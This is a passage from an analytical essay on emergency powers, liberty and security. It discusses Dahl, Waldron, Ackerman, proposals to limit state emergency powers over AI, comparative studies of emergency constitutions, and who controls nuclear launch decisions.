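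Dahl argues that training the experts in ethics as well would not be enough, because no single discipline combines the moral and technical knowledge that rulers need. Anyone who claims to have it could set out policies in a dozen fields for specialists in each to examine. Even technical advice often depends on hunches about how the world works. When the United States decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics with no better data predicted trouble. The Soviet Union did the same, arms control became harder, and by 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads.

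Dahl's best example is a choice between two strategies. The first offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but a war would kill almost everyone in the country. The second makes war much more likely, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of war is 10 per cent under the first strategy and 40 per cent under the second. Both then have an expected loss of about a tenth of the population. Experts might help estimate the probabilities, though Dahl thinks even those would be guesses. But no expertise can show whether a country should prefer the better chance of peace or the certainty that most of its people will survive.

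Dahl also doubts that guardians would stay virtuous, citing Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt. He distinguishes authority that the public delegates and can take back from authority that it gives up permanently. Guardians would have the second kind, so only a revolution could remove them. He adds that subordinates distort what they tell unchecked rulers, and that no regime has found a satisfactory way to select guardians or dismiss bad ones.

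This part of his argument is less damaging to Posner and Vermeule because their president still has to face the voters, though a power delegated in secret may be permanent in practice. The argument about moral judgement, however, applies directly to their president. Blackman (2011) writes in *The Social Cost Frontier* that Posner and Vermeule accept that the best point on the security-liberty frontier depends entirely on the values or preferences of the people in the society. A president can learn a good deal about threats from secret intelligence, but nothing about those values.

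Dahl also believes that even perfect guardians would deprive everyone else of the freedom to help make the laws they live under. Franklin's remark about essential liberty came from a similar dispute, over whether to give up self-government permanently in return for protection. Wittes explains in *Against A Crude Balance* that the family that owned Pennsylvania offered money to defend the colony's frontier if the Assembly acknowledged that it had no power to tax the family's lands.

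Dahl's claim that people learn from their own mistakes is less convincing for powerful technologies, since a country can recover from a bad tax but perhaps not from a nuclear war. His better reply is that undemocratic leaders made the worst blunders of the twentieth century. Elaine Scarry, who writes about nuclear launch, goes further and considers nuclear weapons incompatible with democracy.

Citizens still lack the technical knowledge, as Dahl admits. He would have experts advise and others decide, which works only if the experts can describe the danger to the people deciding. Bostrom thinks that may be impossible for some inventions. An elected committee that hears the evidence in secret would solve part of the problem, but most citizens would have to trust its members.

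### Waldron on balancing

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, politicians and journalists often said that the United States had to strike a new balance between liberty and security against catastrophic attack. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron examined this idea in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003).

Waldron first states the argument for giving up some liberty as precisely as he can. The risk to a person is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. Before the attacks, the public accepted a certain risk in order to have a certain amount of liberty. The attacks showed that this much liberty carried more risk than people had thought, so if they refuse to bear more risk than before, they have to give up some liberty. But Waldron points out that they could instead keep their liberty and accept more danger, which would take more courage. Learning that a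 danger is greater than people thought does not settle which of these a society should do.

Waldron then raises four concerns about balancing. One is that civil liberties are associated with rights, and people who believe in rights often deny that good consequences are enough to override them. The right to a trial, for example, is most useful to a suspect when the government would find it convenient to do without one, so shrinking the right whenever the danger grows would weaken it when suspects most need it. He allows that rights theorists may have to reconsider their indifference to consequences, but he does not think they should simply adopt the cost-benefit reasoning behind the call for a new balance.

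The people who lose liberty may also be different from the people who gain security. Suppose terrorist attacks kill 100 people a year in a country of 10 million. The government acquires a power to detain people without trial and uses it only on an immigrant minority of 200,000. This halves the number of deaths and reduces everyone's risk equally, but 1,000 innocent members of the minority spend a year in detention.

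| Invented figures, per year | Majority (9.8 million) | Minority (200,000) | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Years of life saved, at 40 per person | 1,960 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Years innocent people spend in detention | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For the country as a whole, the measure looks worthwhile even if a year in detention is as bad as losing a year of life. But the minority gains 40 years of life and loses 1,000 years of freedom. Each member's chance of dying in an attack falls by 1 in 200,000, but each faces a 1 in 200 chance of detention.

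Now suppose the government could get the same result by detaining 1,000 people chosen at random from the whole population. Each person's chance of detention would be 1 in 10,000, and many people might accept that in return for more safety. The totals are the same in both cases, so someone who looks only at totals will miss what is wrong with singling out the minority.

Luban (2014) concludes in *Eight fallacies about liberty and security* that people who gain security by giving up someone else's rights are not making a trade-off. The lawyer David Cole made a similar argument in *Enemy Aliens* (2003), that the United States was sacrificing the liberty of foreign nationals for the security of its citizens.

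The example counts against expecting elections to prevent abuse. Some 98 per cent of the population gains from the measure and loses nothing, so a minister who answers only to voters has little reason to end it. A detainee needs a forum that will hear individual cases, usually a court, but Posner and Vermeule would have courts defer to the executive. Waldron also has little faith in courts. He says judges share in popular panic and usually turn out to be more executive-minded than the executive in emergencies.

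Waldron worries that a government which takes away liberty to fight terrorism can use its new powers for other purposes, so people may become safer from terrorists but less safe from the state. In the example, a member of the majority gains only a 1 in 200,000 reduction in the risk of death. If officials began to use the power against the majority too, that gain would disappear once they wrongly detained 1 in 5,000 of its members a year, or about 1,960 people. The majority would therefore be worse off only if the abuse were extensive, and how strong this objection is depends on how often governments abuse such powers.

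Finally, Waldron suspects that many people who call for a new balance have no idea what difference a measure will make to the threat, and that some want reprisal or the comfort of seeing something done. The example assumed that detention saved 50 lives, but a real government rarely has such a figure. In *Terror Conflated?* (2008), the law professor Fionnuala Ni Aolain cites Kent Roach's study of Canada, which created new terrorism offences after the 2001 attacks. Roach argued that if the attackers had planned their crimes in Canada and the police had known, prosecutors could have used existing law to convict them of conspiracy to murder before they boarded the planes. The new offences therefore added little protection, though the same cannot be assumed of measures that help the police discover a plot.

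### Why the executive may misjudge its own response

Posner and Vermeule deny that the executive's mistakes in emergencies lean in any particular direction. If the errors are random, a judge who knows less than the ministry cannot improve on its decisions by being suspicious of them. But if the ministry tends to take too much power, she can correct for that tendency without knowing as much as the ministry does.

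In her review of Posner and Vermeule's book, Ni Aolain thinks the evidence from many countries shows that the errors are skewed. Officials who failed to get certain powers in quiet times can ask again after an attack, when legislators are under pressure to act. She cites Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974 and the Patriot Act, which legislators passed within days or weeks. That speed is weak evidence by itself, because a genuine emergency would also produce quick laws, and she accepts that the pressure is real. The evidence would be stronger if officials had drafted the same powers earlier for some other purpose.

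Aziz Huq, then a lawyer at the Brennan Center, makes that kind of accusation in *Foolish Deference* (2007), another review of the book. He writes that the Bush administration used its speed, initiative and control of information to push through policies it had favoured before the attacks and that had little to do with terrorism. His main example is the Iraq war, which drew resources away from the region where al-Qaeda's leaders were hiding. Congress had voted to authorise the war, but legislators depended on the executive for most of what they knew about Iraq's weapons, so the vote was not enough of a safeguard.

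Huq also disputes the claim that the government had little room left to improve security without reducing liberty. Almost three years after the 9/11 Commission reported, many of its proposals were still waiting in Congress. An efficient government would already have adopted those that didn't reduce liberty.

The interior minister has the same information advantage. Only the ministry knows how many water plants remain vulnerable, and therefore whether the sealed order is still necessary. The ministry will be blamed if it lifts the order too early and someone poisons a city's water, but probably nobody outside will find out if it keeps the order two years longer than necessary. Even an honest minister therefore has reason to err on the side of keeping the power.

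Review after the event can correct this only if the reviewers get the files. Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance*, warns that the executive's control over state secrets can frustrate later inquiries too. Even when the information is disclosed, partisanship can frustrate an inquiry, because the minister's own party may refuse to condemn what was done.

Posner and Vermeule would answer that judges still know too little to help. Huq thinks they can learn. He describes a case in which the Canadian Supreme Court struck down a system of indefinite detention and discussed how judges could gain experience in security matters or use expert advisers. In the United States, specialised judges already issue warrants in national security cases. So if the judge who reads the minister's file has no scientists to check it, the government could provide some who do not work for the ministry.

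These arguments leave room for some deference. Ni Aolain considers some appropriate immediately after an attack but wants scrutiny to increase over time. According to a lecture summary in the Gifford Archives, people must trust leaders to act quickly when lives are in danger, but not to settle the long-term balance between liberty and security.

### Vermeule's reply

Ni Aolain also argues that the supposed conflict between rights and security is artificial. Vermeule's 2014 response applies best to this argument. He says the tradeoff thesis survives even if liberty is part of security. On her view, a government that detains a suspect without trial increases the part of security that is protection from attack and reduces the part that is protection from the state, so it still has to choose between them. Vermeule adds that no critic has offered a framework that is both well specified and different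 from his own.

Waldron's remark that new powers may make people less safe from the state describes the same choice. Ni Aolain herself accepts that there is some trade-off and that neither liberty nor security is absolute.

The reply does not deal with distribution, because a graph with a single axis for liberty cannot show whose liberty was lost. Vermeule (2007) comes closer to an answer in *A New Deal for Civil Liberties*, which sets out what he thinks follows from the views of another legal scholar, Cass Sunstein. On those views, measures against terrorism take liberty from the few people the state watches, searches or detains and give it to the many who live in fear. If the many gain more than the few lose, total liberty increases. Vermeule does not say that every such measure passes this test.

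In the example of the immigrant minority, this calculation set 2,000 years of life against 1,000 years of detention. It shows that the majority gains more than the minority loses, but the minority's complaint is about who bears the loss. The same essay criticises courts that create expensive rights for detainees without asking who will bear the cost, and calls that question "all-important". It is just as important to ask who bears the burden of security, which in this example is the minority.

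The essay also rejects the idea that rights are exempt from such calculations. Criminal courts acquit a defendant when there is reasonable doubt, on the traditional view that it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to be convicted. Vermeule objects that the ten may go on to harm other innocent people, and sees no good basis for the number ten. Someone who accepts this will not be persuaded by Waldron's point about rights. But then the result depends heavily on who does the calculation, and in an emergency Posner and Vermeule would leave it largely to the executive.

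The existence of a frontier also doesn't show that the executive can find it. Blackman reports that Vermeule calls the frontier an "expository device" and not an empirical claim about security policy. The blog post *On trading off security and liberty* (2011) accepts that liberty and security sometimes conflict but argues that the real curve may be jagged. At some point, such as the start of warrantless surveillance, a small gain in security might require a drastic loss of liberty. New measures may also move the curve, so officials cannot tell where they are on it.

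The post concludes that people should lean towards keeping the liberties they have. Uncertainty alone does not justify this, because officials who cannot measure the harm a policy does cannot measure the harm of going without it either. The conclusion also depends on Huq's and Ni Aolain's claim that governments tend to err towards taking too much power.

On the fifteenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks, Vermeule (2016) still held, in *Trading liberty for security*, that American law had traded some liberty for greater gains in security. Critics can accept the whole tradeoff thesis but deny that the gains were greater, because that is a question of evidence.

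### What the critics must concede

Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, acknowledges that his earlier article did not address the possibility that rights are worth nothing without security. If that is true, it makes no sense to ask people to be braver for the sake of their rights. He takes up this possibility using the philosopher Henry Shue's book *Basic Rights*. *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, by Tamar Meisels, reaches a similar point from social contract theory. If people set up a state to be safe, then personal safety is a prerequisite of liberty and cannot simply be balanced against it.

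The concession is small for ordinary terrorism, because security comes in degrees. In the country where attacks kill 100 people a year, each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in one that year. People facing that risk can still vote, publish and go to court. The security they need to use their rights may be much less than the most a government could provide.

A catastrophe of the kind Bostrom describes, however, could kill the people whose rights accountability protects, and a devastated country might have no parliament or courts left to hold its government to account. If only an unaccountable measure could prevent that, refusing it could destroy accountability anyway. Neither Dahl's hope that people will learn from their mistakes nor Waldron's appeal to courage would help in that case. The critics therefore cannot insist that a society keep accountability whatever the consequences.

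Opponents of the trade can still ask how likely the catastrophe has to be to justify trading away accountability, and who decides. During the Cold War, Western governments were willing to risk the destruction of their own societies, partly to keep governing themselves. Dahl describes how defenders of nuclear deterrence argued that some risk of nuclear war was justified because giving up the weapons would almost certainly mean submitting to the Soviet Union, and might itself lead to war. Many people who thought that risk acceptable would presumably have judged differently if war had been nearly certain and the loss of self-government only temporary.

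## The case for limited powers set in advance

The middle position depends on a law, passed before the emergency, that settles who may take extra powers, for how long, and who can end them. The constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman worked out a detailed version after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He wanted it to provide stability by protecting against a second attack and ending public panic after the first.

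Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, shares Posner and Vermeule's doubts about judges in a crisis. Even Justice Hugo Black, whom he calls a great civil libertarian, voted to uphold the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Lawyers and politicians turned against that decision over the following decades, but Ackerman thinks terrorist attacks will come too often for such a slow recovery. He expects each attack to produce more repressive laws than the last.

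He also thinks people misjudge the danger. Terrorists may kill huge numbers of people, but they cannot take over the government as an invading army could. The state will survive, and the greater risk is that it keeps too much power for too long. Calling the response a war increases that risk, because a war on terrorism might never end the way wars between states do, with a surrender or a treaty.

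### How the rising majorities work

Under Ackerman's scheme, a president or prime minister may declare an emergency alone, but only for a week, or for two at most if the legislature is not sitting. The emergency then lapses unless a simple majority of the legislature votes to continue it for two or three months. Extending it for another two months requires 60 per cent of the vote, the two months after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent.

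| Stage | Votes needed to continue | Votes that end it |
|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | The legislature has not yet voted |
| Next two or three months | 51 | 50 |
| Next two months | 60 | 41 |
| Next two months | 70 | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80 | 21 |

The last row matches Ackerman's figure of 21 per cent for the share of the legislature that can eventually end an emergency. The 80-vote rule first applies a little over six months after the declaration, or a little over seven if the first approval lasted three months.

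If 90 members support the emergency at first and eight withdraw their support before each later vote, the first three votes pass with 90, 82 and 74. The fourth fails with 66, although almost two-thirds of the members still want to continue. Ackerman intends this result. He expects legislators who are afraid of looking weak to vote yes right after an attack, when their votes hardly matter, and to point to that record when they later vote no. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes also has a reason to use the powers with restraint.

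The drawback is that 21 members can end an emergency while the danger is real, or demand unrelated favours for keeping it going. Ackerman replies that repeated, devastating attacks would produce the necessary 80 votes. He also wrote in The American Prospect that he had no stake in the exact numbers.

His scheme looks less extreme compared with existing American law. Under the National Emergencies Act, which Congress passed in 1976 to control presidential emergencies, a declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it by publishing a notice and informing Congress. In November 2001, President Bush renewed an emergency over Iran that was 22 years old. The act requires each house to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency, but as of 2004, according to Ackerman, neither had ever done so. Congress can end an emergency only by a resolution that the president may veto.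 Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so 34 senators can help a president keep an emergency going even if the other 66 want to end it.

South Africa's constitution comes closest to Ackerman's scheme. It lets a simple majority approve an emergency and extend it once, for up to three months, but each further extension needs 60 per cent of the National Assembly. When Ackerman wrote, the governing party held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 per cent, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own. Under a 70 per cent rule, it would have needed 14 votes from other parties.

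Some constitutions instead limit how long an emergency can last. Poland allows 90 days and one extension of 60. Ackerman objects that if the danger outlasts the deadline, the government will be tempted to break the law. The Roman Republic had a stricter rule, under which a dictator held office for at most six months and could not be renewed. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators over three hundred years, and none overstayed, although Sulla and Julius Caesar later took the title without the limit. Unlike modern rules, the Roman rule also barred the consul who appointed the dictator from choosing himself.

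A president might try to escape the rising majorities by declaring a new emergency as soon as the old one lapsed. Ackerman would therefore start the new vote at the old threshold and lower it in steps every two months. If a president ignored a failed vote, the courts would step in, and their task would be easy because they would only have to compare the count with the threshold, such as 75 votes when 80 were required.

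Votes are of little use to legislators who know only what the executive tells them, which was Huq's complaint about the Iraq war. Ackerman would give opposition parties the chair and most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The executive would have to show these committees every document immediately, and the committees would decide how much to publish. In Bovens's terms, the forum would get the information it needs while it can still stop the measure. After the emergency, another committee led by the opposition would have a year to report on how the government had used its powers. Ackerman would also forbid censorship and any change to the basic laws on the legislature, the courts and the executive.

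### Waiting for an attack

Ackerman would allow a declaration of emergency only after an actual attack. He argues that security services always report serious threats and mark the reports top secret, so the public cannot tell whether a warning is justified, whereas everyone can see that an attack has happened.

Requiring an attack before the powers can be used is a good safeguard against invented emergencies, but it rules out acting early. Nobody has yet attacked the water plants, so the interior minister could not use Ackerman's powers to stop sales of the program. A government that discovered one of Bostrom's black balls could not use them either, even though the first attack might be the catastrophe it needed to prevent.

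Ackerman designed his scheme for occasional terrorist attacks that don't threaten the state's survival. He accepts that a threat to the state's existence may justify much wider powers, and he recommends separate rules for different kinds of emergency. Canada already has such rules. Its parliament must renew an emergency every 30 days if it was declared over a terrorist threat, but only every 120 days if it was declared over a war. A law for dangerous technologies would need its own trigger, and it would have to let the government act on evidence of a danger without making the government the only judge of that evidence.

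### Cole's objection

The main power Ackerman would grant is preventive detention, which would let the authorities hold suspects for 45 to 60 days on weaker evidence than criminal law normally requires. A prosecutor would have to state the grounds to a judge soon after the arrest, but the detainee could not yet dispute them. Detainees would have lawyers and the protection of an absolute ban on torture. The security services would have to compensate innocent detainees out of their own budgets, which would give the services a reason to let people go.

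Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, considers this wrong whatever the time limit, because it lets the government lock up innocent people to reassure everyone else. By January 2004 the United States had detained more than 5,000 foreign nationals in its campaign against terrorism and had found none of them to be involved with al-Qaeda or the 2001 attacks. It charged three with a terrorist crime, and two of them won acquittals on those charges. Cole finds the same failure in the round-up of several thousand foreigners after a series of bombings in 1919 and in the wartime internment of 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry. He argues that the government's mistake was to detain people because of their origins or associations, and that a shorter emergency would not have corrected it.

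He adds that most detentions would happen in the first weeks, before the larger majorities are required. Except for three people held as "enemy combatants", the government made all its domestic detentions after the 2001 attacks without using emergency powers. A limit on declared emergencies doesn't constrain a government when ordinary law already allows what it wants to do.

Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, replies that he meant detention on limited evidence, not on none. He imagines a new virus that escapes from a laboratory and that no test can detect for sixty days. Each person living nearby has a small chance of carrying it. He argues that if it is right to quarantine these people, treat them decently and pay them, it can be right to detain people who each have a small chance of belonging to a terrorist group. He also argues for acting quickly, because a group able to carry out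 one large attack may well have prepared a second in advance, knowing that the country would be on alert after the first.

As Ackerman himself says, the comparison holds only if detention makes a second attack much less likely. Living beside the laboratory is evidence of exposure to the virus. The government's grounds for suspicion seem to have been far weaker evidence of terrorism, since it detained more than 5,000 people and found no member of al-Qaeda among them. Ackerman doubts that past cases can settle the matter, but his argument about second attacks shows only that finding the plotters is urgent, and mass detention may not find them.

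Cole's other point, that many powers cannot work for a few months and then stop, matters more for technology. Agencies looking for hidden plotters, for example, need surveillance for as long as the search lasts. Even an unused emergency power can do harm. In 1950 Congress authorised the detention of dangerous people in certain emergencies. No president ever declared one under that law, but the FBI used it to justify spying on people it might one day detain. By 1954 its list had 26,174 names, and in the 1960s it included Martin Luther King. A government that prepared in advance to seize dangerous AI systems would similarly have a reason to watch the people who build them.

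### Emergency powers over AI

In October 2026 the Cato Institute proposed limiting emergency powers before governors use them on AI. Its proposal cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and warns that such beliefs could make emergency rule seem normal before any emergency occurs.

American governors already have broad emergency powers. Many state disaster laws, which legislators wrote with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. They often let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. The R Street Institute's *Checks, Balances and Emergencies* (2021) points out that a state legislature usually cannot cancel one order without ending the whole emergency and cancelling all the others. In some states it cannot end the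 emergency at all.

Cato would let a governor declare an AI emergency only on objective, verifiable findings, such as proof that an AI system had disrupted the power grid. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would an AI company's warning without independent review. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period such as 14 days. Even if approved, it would expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as taking over property or suspending unrelated laws.

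These rules would still let a governor respond in the first hours, and unlike Ackerman's, they might allow action before anyone had been hurt. But Cato asks for a new vote at each renewal without requiring a larger majority, so 51 members out of 100 could renew an emergency indefinitely. Cato also suggests that the technical body making the findings should be independent of the company whose system caused the incident. The interior ministry's own scientists would meet that condition, so to guard against the bias that Huq and Ni Aolain describe, the body would have to be independent of the governor too.

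Cato bases its argument for legislating early on the Covid-19 pandemic, when several states decided how much power a governor should have while the governor was using it. Michigan's governor relied on a 1945 law that allowed her to extend an emergency indefinitely. The Maine Policy Institute records that the state's Supreme Court struck down the law in October 2020, though Postell (2022), in *State Legislative Capacity During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, reads the ruling as at most a narrower interpretation of the law. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution to end emergency declarations after 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Kentucky's legislature set a 30-day limit. Cato considers these changes sensible but late, and more partisan than they needed to be.

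Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, counts sixteen states that have moved emergency powers from governors to legislatures. He thinks the states overcorrected, and argues that most of these reforms cripple the response to a crisis without making governors more accountable. The length of the deadline can hardly be the whole problem, since Kentucky gives its governor about four times as long as Ackerman would give a president. Schwab's criticism is more convincing where the legislature cannot meet in time, because the governor's powers would then lapse while the disaster continued. Germany's constitution addresses this problem by letting a small joint committee act for parliament during a heightened state of emergency.

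### Whether written limits hold

All these proposals assume that governments will obey the rules. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, examined the emergency clauses of up to 351 past and present constitutions and built an index of the power they give to the executive. It has six elements:

- who can declare an emergency
- whether anyone else must approve it
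- which events justify it
- whether parliament can be dissolved
- whether the government can suspend basic rights
- whether it can censor the press or take property without proper compensation.

Each element counts equally, and the total runs from 0, for the tightest limits, to 1, for no effective limits. The first three elements measure how hard it is to declare an emergency, and the last three measure what a government gains by declaring one. Very different constitutions can therefore get the same score. A constitution that lets a president declare an emergency alone on the broadest grounds, but grants no extra powers, scores 0.5, as does one with the strictest rules for declaring an emergency and unlimited powers afterwards.

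Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31 on the index, so a country's emergency clauses reveal little about how it is governed. The index covers only the text of constitutions, not ordinary statutes such as the National Emergencies Act. None of its six elements records how long an emergency may last or how large a majority must renew it, so the index cannot be used to test Ackerman's main idea.

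A second study, *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022), examined what governments did in 853 declared emergencies and judged 115 of them, about 13 per cent, unlawful. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its powers during it, or prolonged it past the legal limit. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did, and emergencies that followed political turmoil were more often unlawful than those that followed natural disasters. Among the 97 emergencies that governments declared in response to domestic events, violations were more common where the constitution listed more grounds for an emergency.

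Surprisingly, an emergency was more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve it, although supporters of limits recommend this kind of check. One possible reason is that an extra requirement gives governments another rule to break. Another is that the check may deter mainly governments that respect the law. Suppose governments would declare 100 emergencies without a second chamber, 13 of them unlawful. If the second chamber prevents 40 of the lawful ones and none of the unlawful ones, the unlawful share rises from 13 per cent to about 22, even though the number of unlawful emergencies is the same. The finding shows that requiring a second chamber's approval does not guarantee against abuse, though not that second chambers cause it.

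Part of this pattern reversed during the pandemic. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and also more likely where the rule of law was stronger. More permissive emergency clauses also raised the risk. This last result fits the earlier finding about long lists of grounds, and is evidence against the idea that a government with broad legal powers won't need to break the law.

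Hungary shows how an emergency can become permanent without an open breach of the rules. Gárdos-Orosz and Burján's *From Constitutional Risk Management to Constitutional Risk Management (Emergency Law Misuse)* describes how the government introduced a "state of danger" in March 2020 and made it normal over the next four years through repeated declarations. But the limits in Hungary's 2011 constitution were loose, with a score of 0.71 on the index, more than twice the average. Hungary is therefore better evidence of what happens under loose limits than of whether strict ones would have held.

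Two older studies of whether emergency clauses affect repression reached opposite conclusions. The political scientist Christian Davenport (1996) found that governments were less willing to use political repression if their constitutions mentioned martial law or a state of emergency. Linda Camp Keith and Steven Poe (2004) built on his work by examining how strict the clauses were. They found that during domestic turmoil, governments committed more abuses such as torture and killing where the clauses restrained the executive more tightly.

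Both results could be correct, because the studies compared different things. Having a clause may restrain a government overall, even if a stricter clause does not restrain it further during unrest. The direction of causation is also uncertain. South Africa and Poland wrote strict limits because earlier governments had abused emergency rule, so strict clauses may be most common where the police and army were already prone to violence. Neither study can show what would have happened in the same country under a different constitution.

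### Which limits have evidence behind them

The evidence is mostly about who declares an emergency and on what grounds. The more inventive proposals have had little or no trial.

| Design feature | Support |
|---|---|
| Few permitted grounds for an emergency | Some evidence: Bjørnskov and colleagues found more violations where constitutions list more grounds |
| Renewal by someone other than the executive | Evidence from one country: American presidents renewed their own emergencies for decades |
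| A fixed end with no renewal | Evidence from one case: the Roman dictatorship, for about three centuries |
| Approval by a second chamber | Unfavourable evidence, though it may not reflect more abuse |
| Tighter restraints on the executive in general | Conflicting evidence: Keith and Poe found more abuse with stricter clauses, but permissive ones raised the risk of unlawful emergencies during the pandemic |
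| Rising majorities for each renewal | Argument alone; South Africa has a two-step version |
| Opposition control of oversight committees | Argument alone |
| An actual attack, or an independent technical finding, as the trigger | Argument alone |
| A list of permitted powers for each kind of emergency | Argument alone |
| Compensation from the security services' own budget | Argument alone |

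## Nuclear weapons: do speed and secrecy rule out democratic control?

Rising majorities and independent findings are of little use when nobody has time to vote or read the evidence. A president who learns that missiles are on their way has only minutes to respond. Nuclear weapons are therefore the longest-running test of whether a technology can force a country to accept less accountable control. In return, governments promise the stability of avoiding war, because enemies who expect retaliation should not attack.

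### Who can order a launch

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space that support this power. Military leaders may advise the president, but according to the agency, they must then transmit and carry out the order.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how a US president orders a nuclear strike. An officer follows the president everywhere with a briefcase that holds a short menu of attack plans and secure communications equipment. The president chooses a plan and proves his identity with a code printed on a card. A command centre in the Pentagon can then send the order to the launch crews within a minute. Land-based missiles, which cannot be recalled after launch, can leave their silos about two minutes after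 the order arrives. The crews vote for the launch by turning keys. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers, and votes from two crews are enough to launch the missiles even if the other six officers refuse.

*Governing the Bomb* (Born, Gill and Hänggi, 2010) compares eight nuclear states. In France, a decision to use nuclear weapons would generally involve only the president, the head of his private military staff and the chief of the defence staff. A launch requires a presidential code and a military code, and a 1964 presidential decree keeps parliament out of it. Israel has never admitted having nuclear weapons, and its military censor forbids the press to mention them, so outsiders know very little. A few officials under the prime minister seem to control the arsenal, and two people have to authorise a launch.

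In all eight states, the head of state or government has the formal power to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. None leaves the decision to the military alone, and the courts have almost no role. Democracies and dictatorships have ended up with much the same arrangement, which could mean that nuclear weapons require one-person control. But leaders everywhere might also prefer to keep such a power for themselves, whether or not the weapons require it.

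### Deudney's despotism and the history of speed

The political theorist Daniel Deudney thinks nuclear weapons do rule out democratic control. *Liberal democracy and nuclear despotism* (Doyle, 2013) quotes him as calling nuclear explosives "intrinsically despotic". An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and detecting it takes up part of that time. A state that wants to respond must therefore settle in advance who will decide, and only one person acting alone can decide fast enough. That person cannot consult a legislature, and nobody represents the people the decision will affect. Deudney adds that this makes nuclear war more likely, because a lone individual is fallible and corruptible.

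The history fits this argument badly. The secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the directive under which the first two atomic bombs were dropped on Japan. President Truman had accepted the plan but, according to Knight-Boyle, did not issue the order himself. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army learned that a third bomb would soon be ready. By then, Truman had decided that nobody should drop it without his express authority. In 1948 he explained that he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb, and the National Security Council formalized the rule that September. The bombs had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off.

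In those years the American bomber force expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war, which would have given Congress ample time to meet. Truman kept the decision to use the bomb to himself in order to prevent its use. The need to use it within minutes became the main justification for the president's sole control only later.

When speed did become urgent, presidents first responded by sharing the power to use nuclear weapons with military commanders. In 1956 President Eisenhower authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. In 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a subordinate commander could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Until 1968, standing orders also called for an automatic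 nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Presidents gradually withdrew these permissions, apparently ending the last formal one in 1992.

The demand for speed rules out a debate in Congress, but it is compatible with giving the power to use nuclear weapons to one president or to several generals. Kennedy remarked in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the decision to be his, and that history had given him the power.

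Deudney could answer that speed explains why the rule has lasted, even if not how it began. That is plausible for retaliation. He also concedes that the despotism has not spread to the rest of government, because the leaders of nuclear states still face elections, courts and legislatures.

### Van Buuren on what a state could change

Sterre van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), tries to distinguish the limits on democracy caused by the weapons themselves from those caused by strategy. She starts with three ways citizens can control a decision. In representative control, they choose and can remove the people who decide. In pluralist control, organisations such as parties, unions and rival branches of government compete to influence the decision. In participatory control, citizens take part directly, for example by voting in a referendum or refusing to fight. A policy is democratic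 if at least one of these gives citizens real power over it, and all three require political freedom, equality and enough information.

For the sake of argument, van Buuren accepts that nuclear weapons deter attacks and that this benefit outweighs their risks. A state that doubted either point could regain democratic control by disarming.

Giving one leader the launch decision rules out pluralist and participatory control at the moment of use. Van Buuren argues that this is necessary only if four further claims are all true.

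The first argument, that the decision is urgent, is strongest for retaliation, which may have to happen within minutes. A leader considering a first strike has more time because no missile is incoming. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on a first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. A public debate might provoke the enemy into striking first, but the president could still consult a small group of legislators or judges.

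The second is that retaliation is worth carrying out. It cannot stop missiles already in flight, but by retaliating, a large country that survived the first blow might destroy weapons the enemy had kept in reserve. A small country might have nothing left to protect. According to a British estimate from 1954, ten 10-megaton warheads could effectively destroy the United Kingdom. The threat of retaliation may still prevent an attack, but some theorists believe the mere possibility of retaliation would be enough to deter an enemy.

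Even if retaliation is necessary, it may not have to be quick. Submarines at sea should survive an attack and could fire days or weeks later. India has chosen this kind of delayed retaliation. But one strike on the capital could kill everyone entitled to give the order.

Finally, the order would have to come from one elected leader. But a state can delegate the decision. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister for the captain to open if an attack has destroyed the government, and France appears to have arranged for an unnamed official in the provinces to take over in wartime. Voters, though, cannot judge instructions they have never seen or an official whose name is secret. Van Buuren concludes that the wish for democratic authority is partly self-defeating, because an elected leader who must give the order himself has to do so before the missiles kill him, which leaves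 no time to consult anyone.

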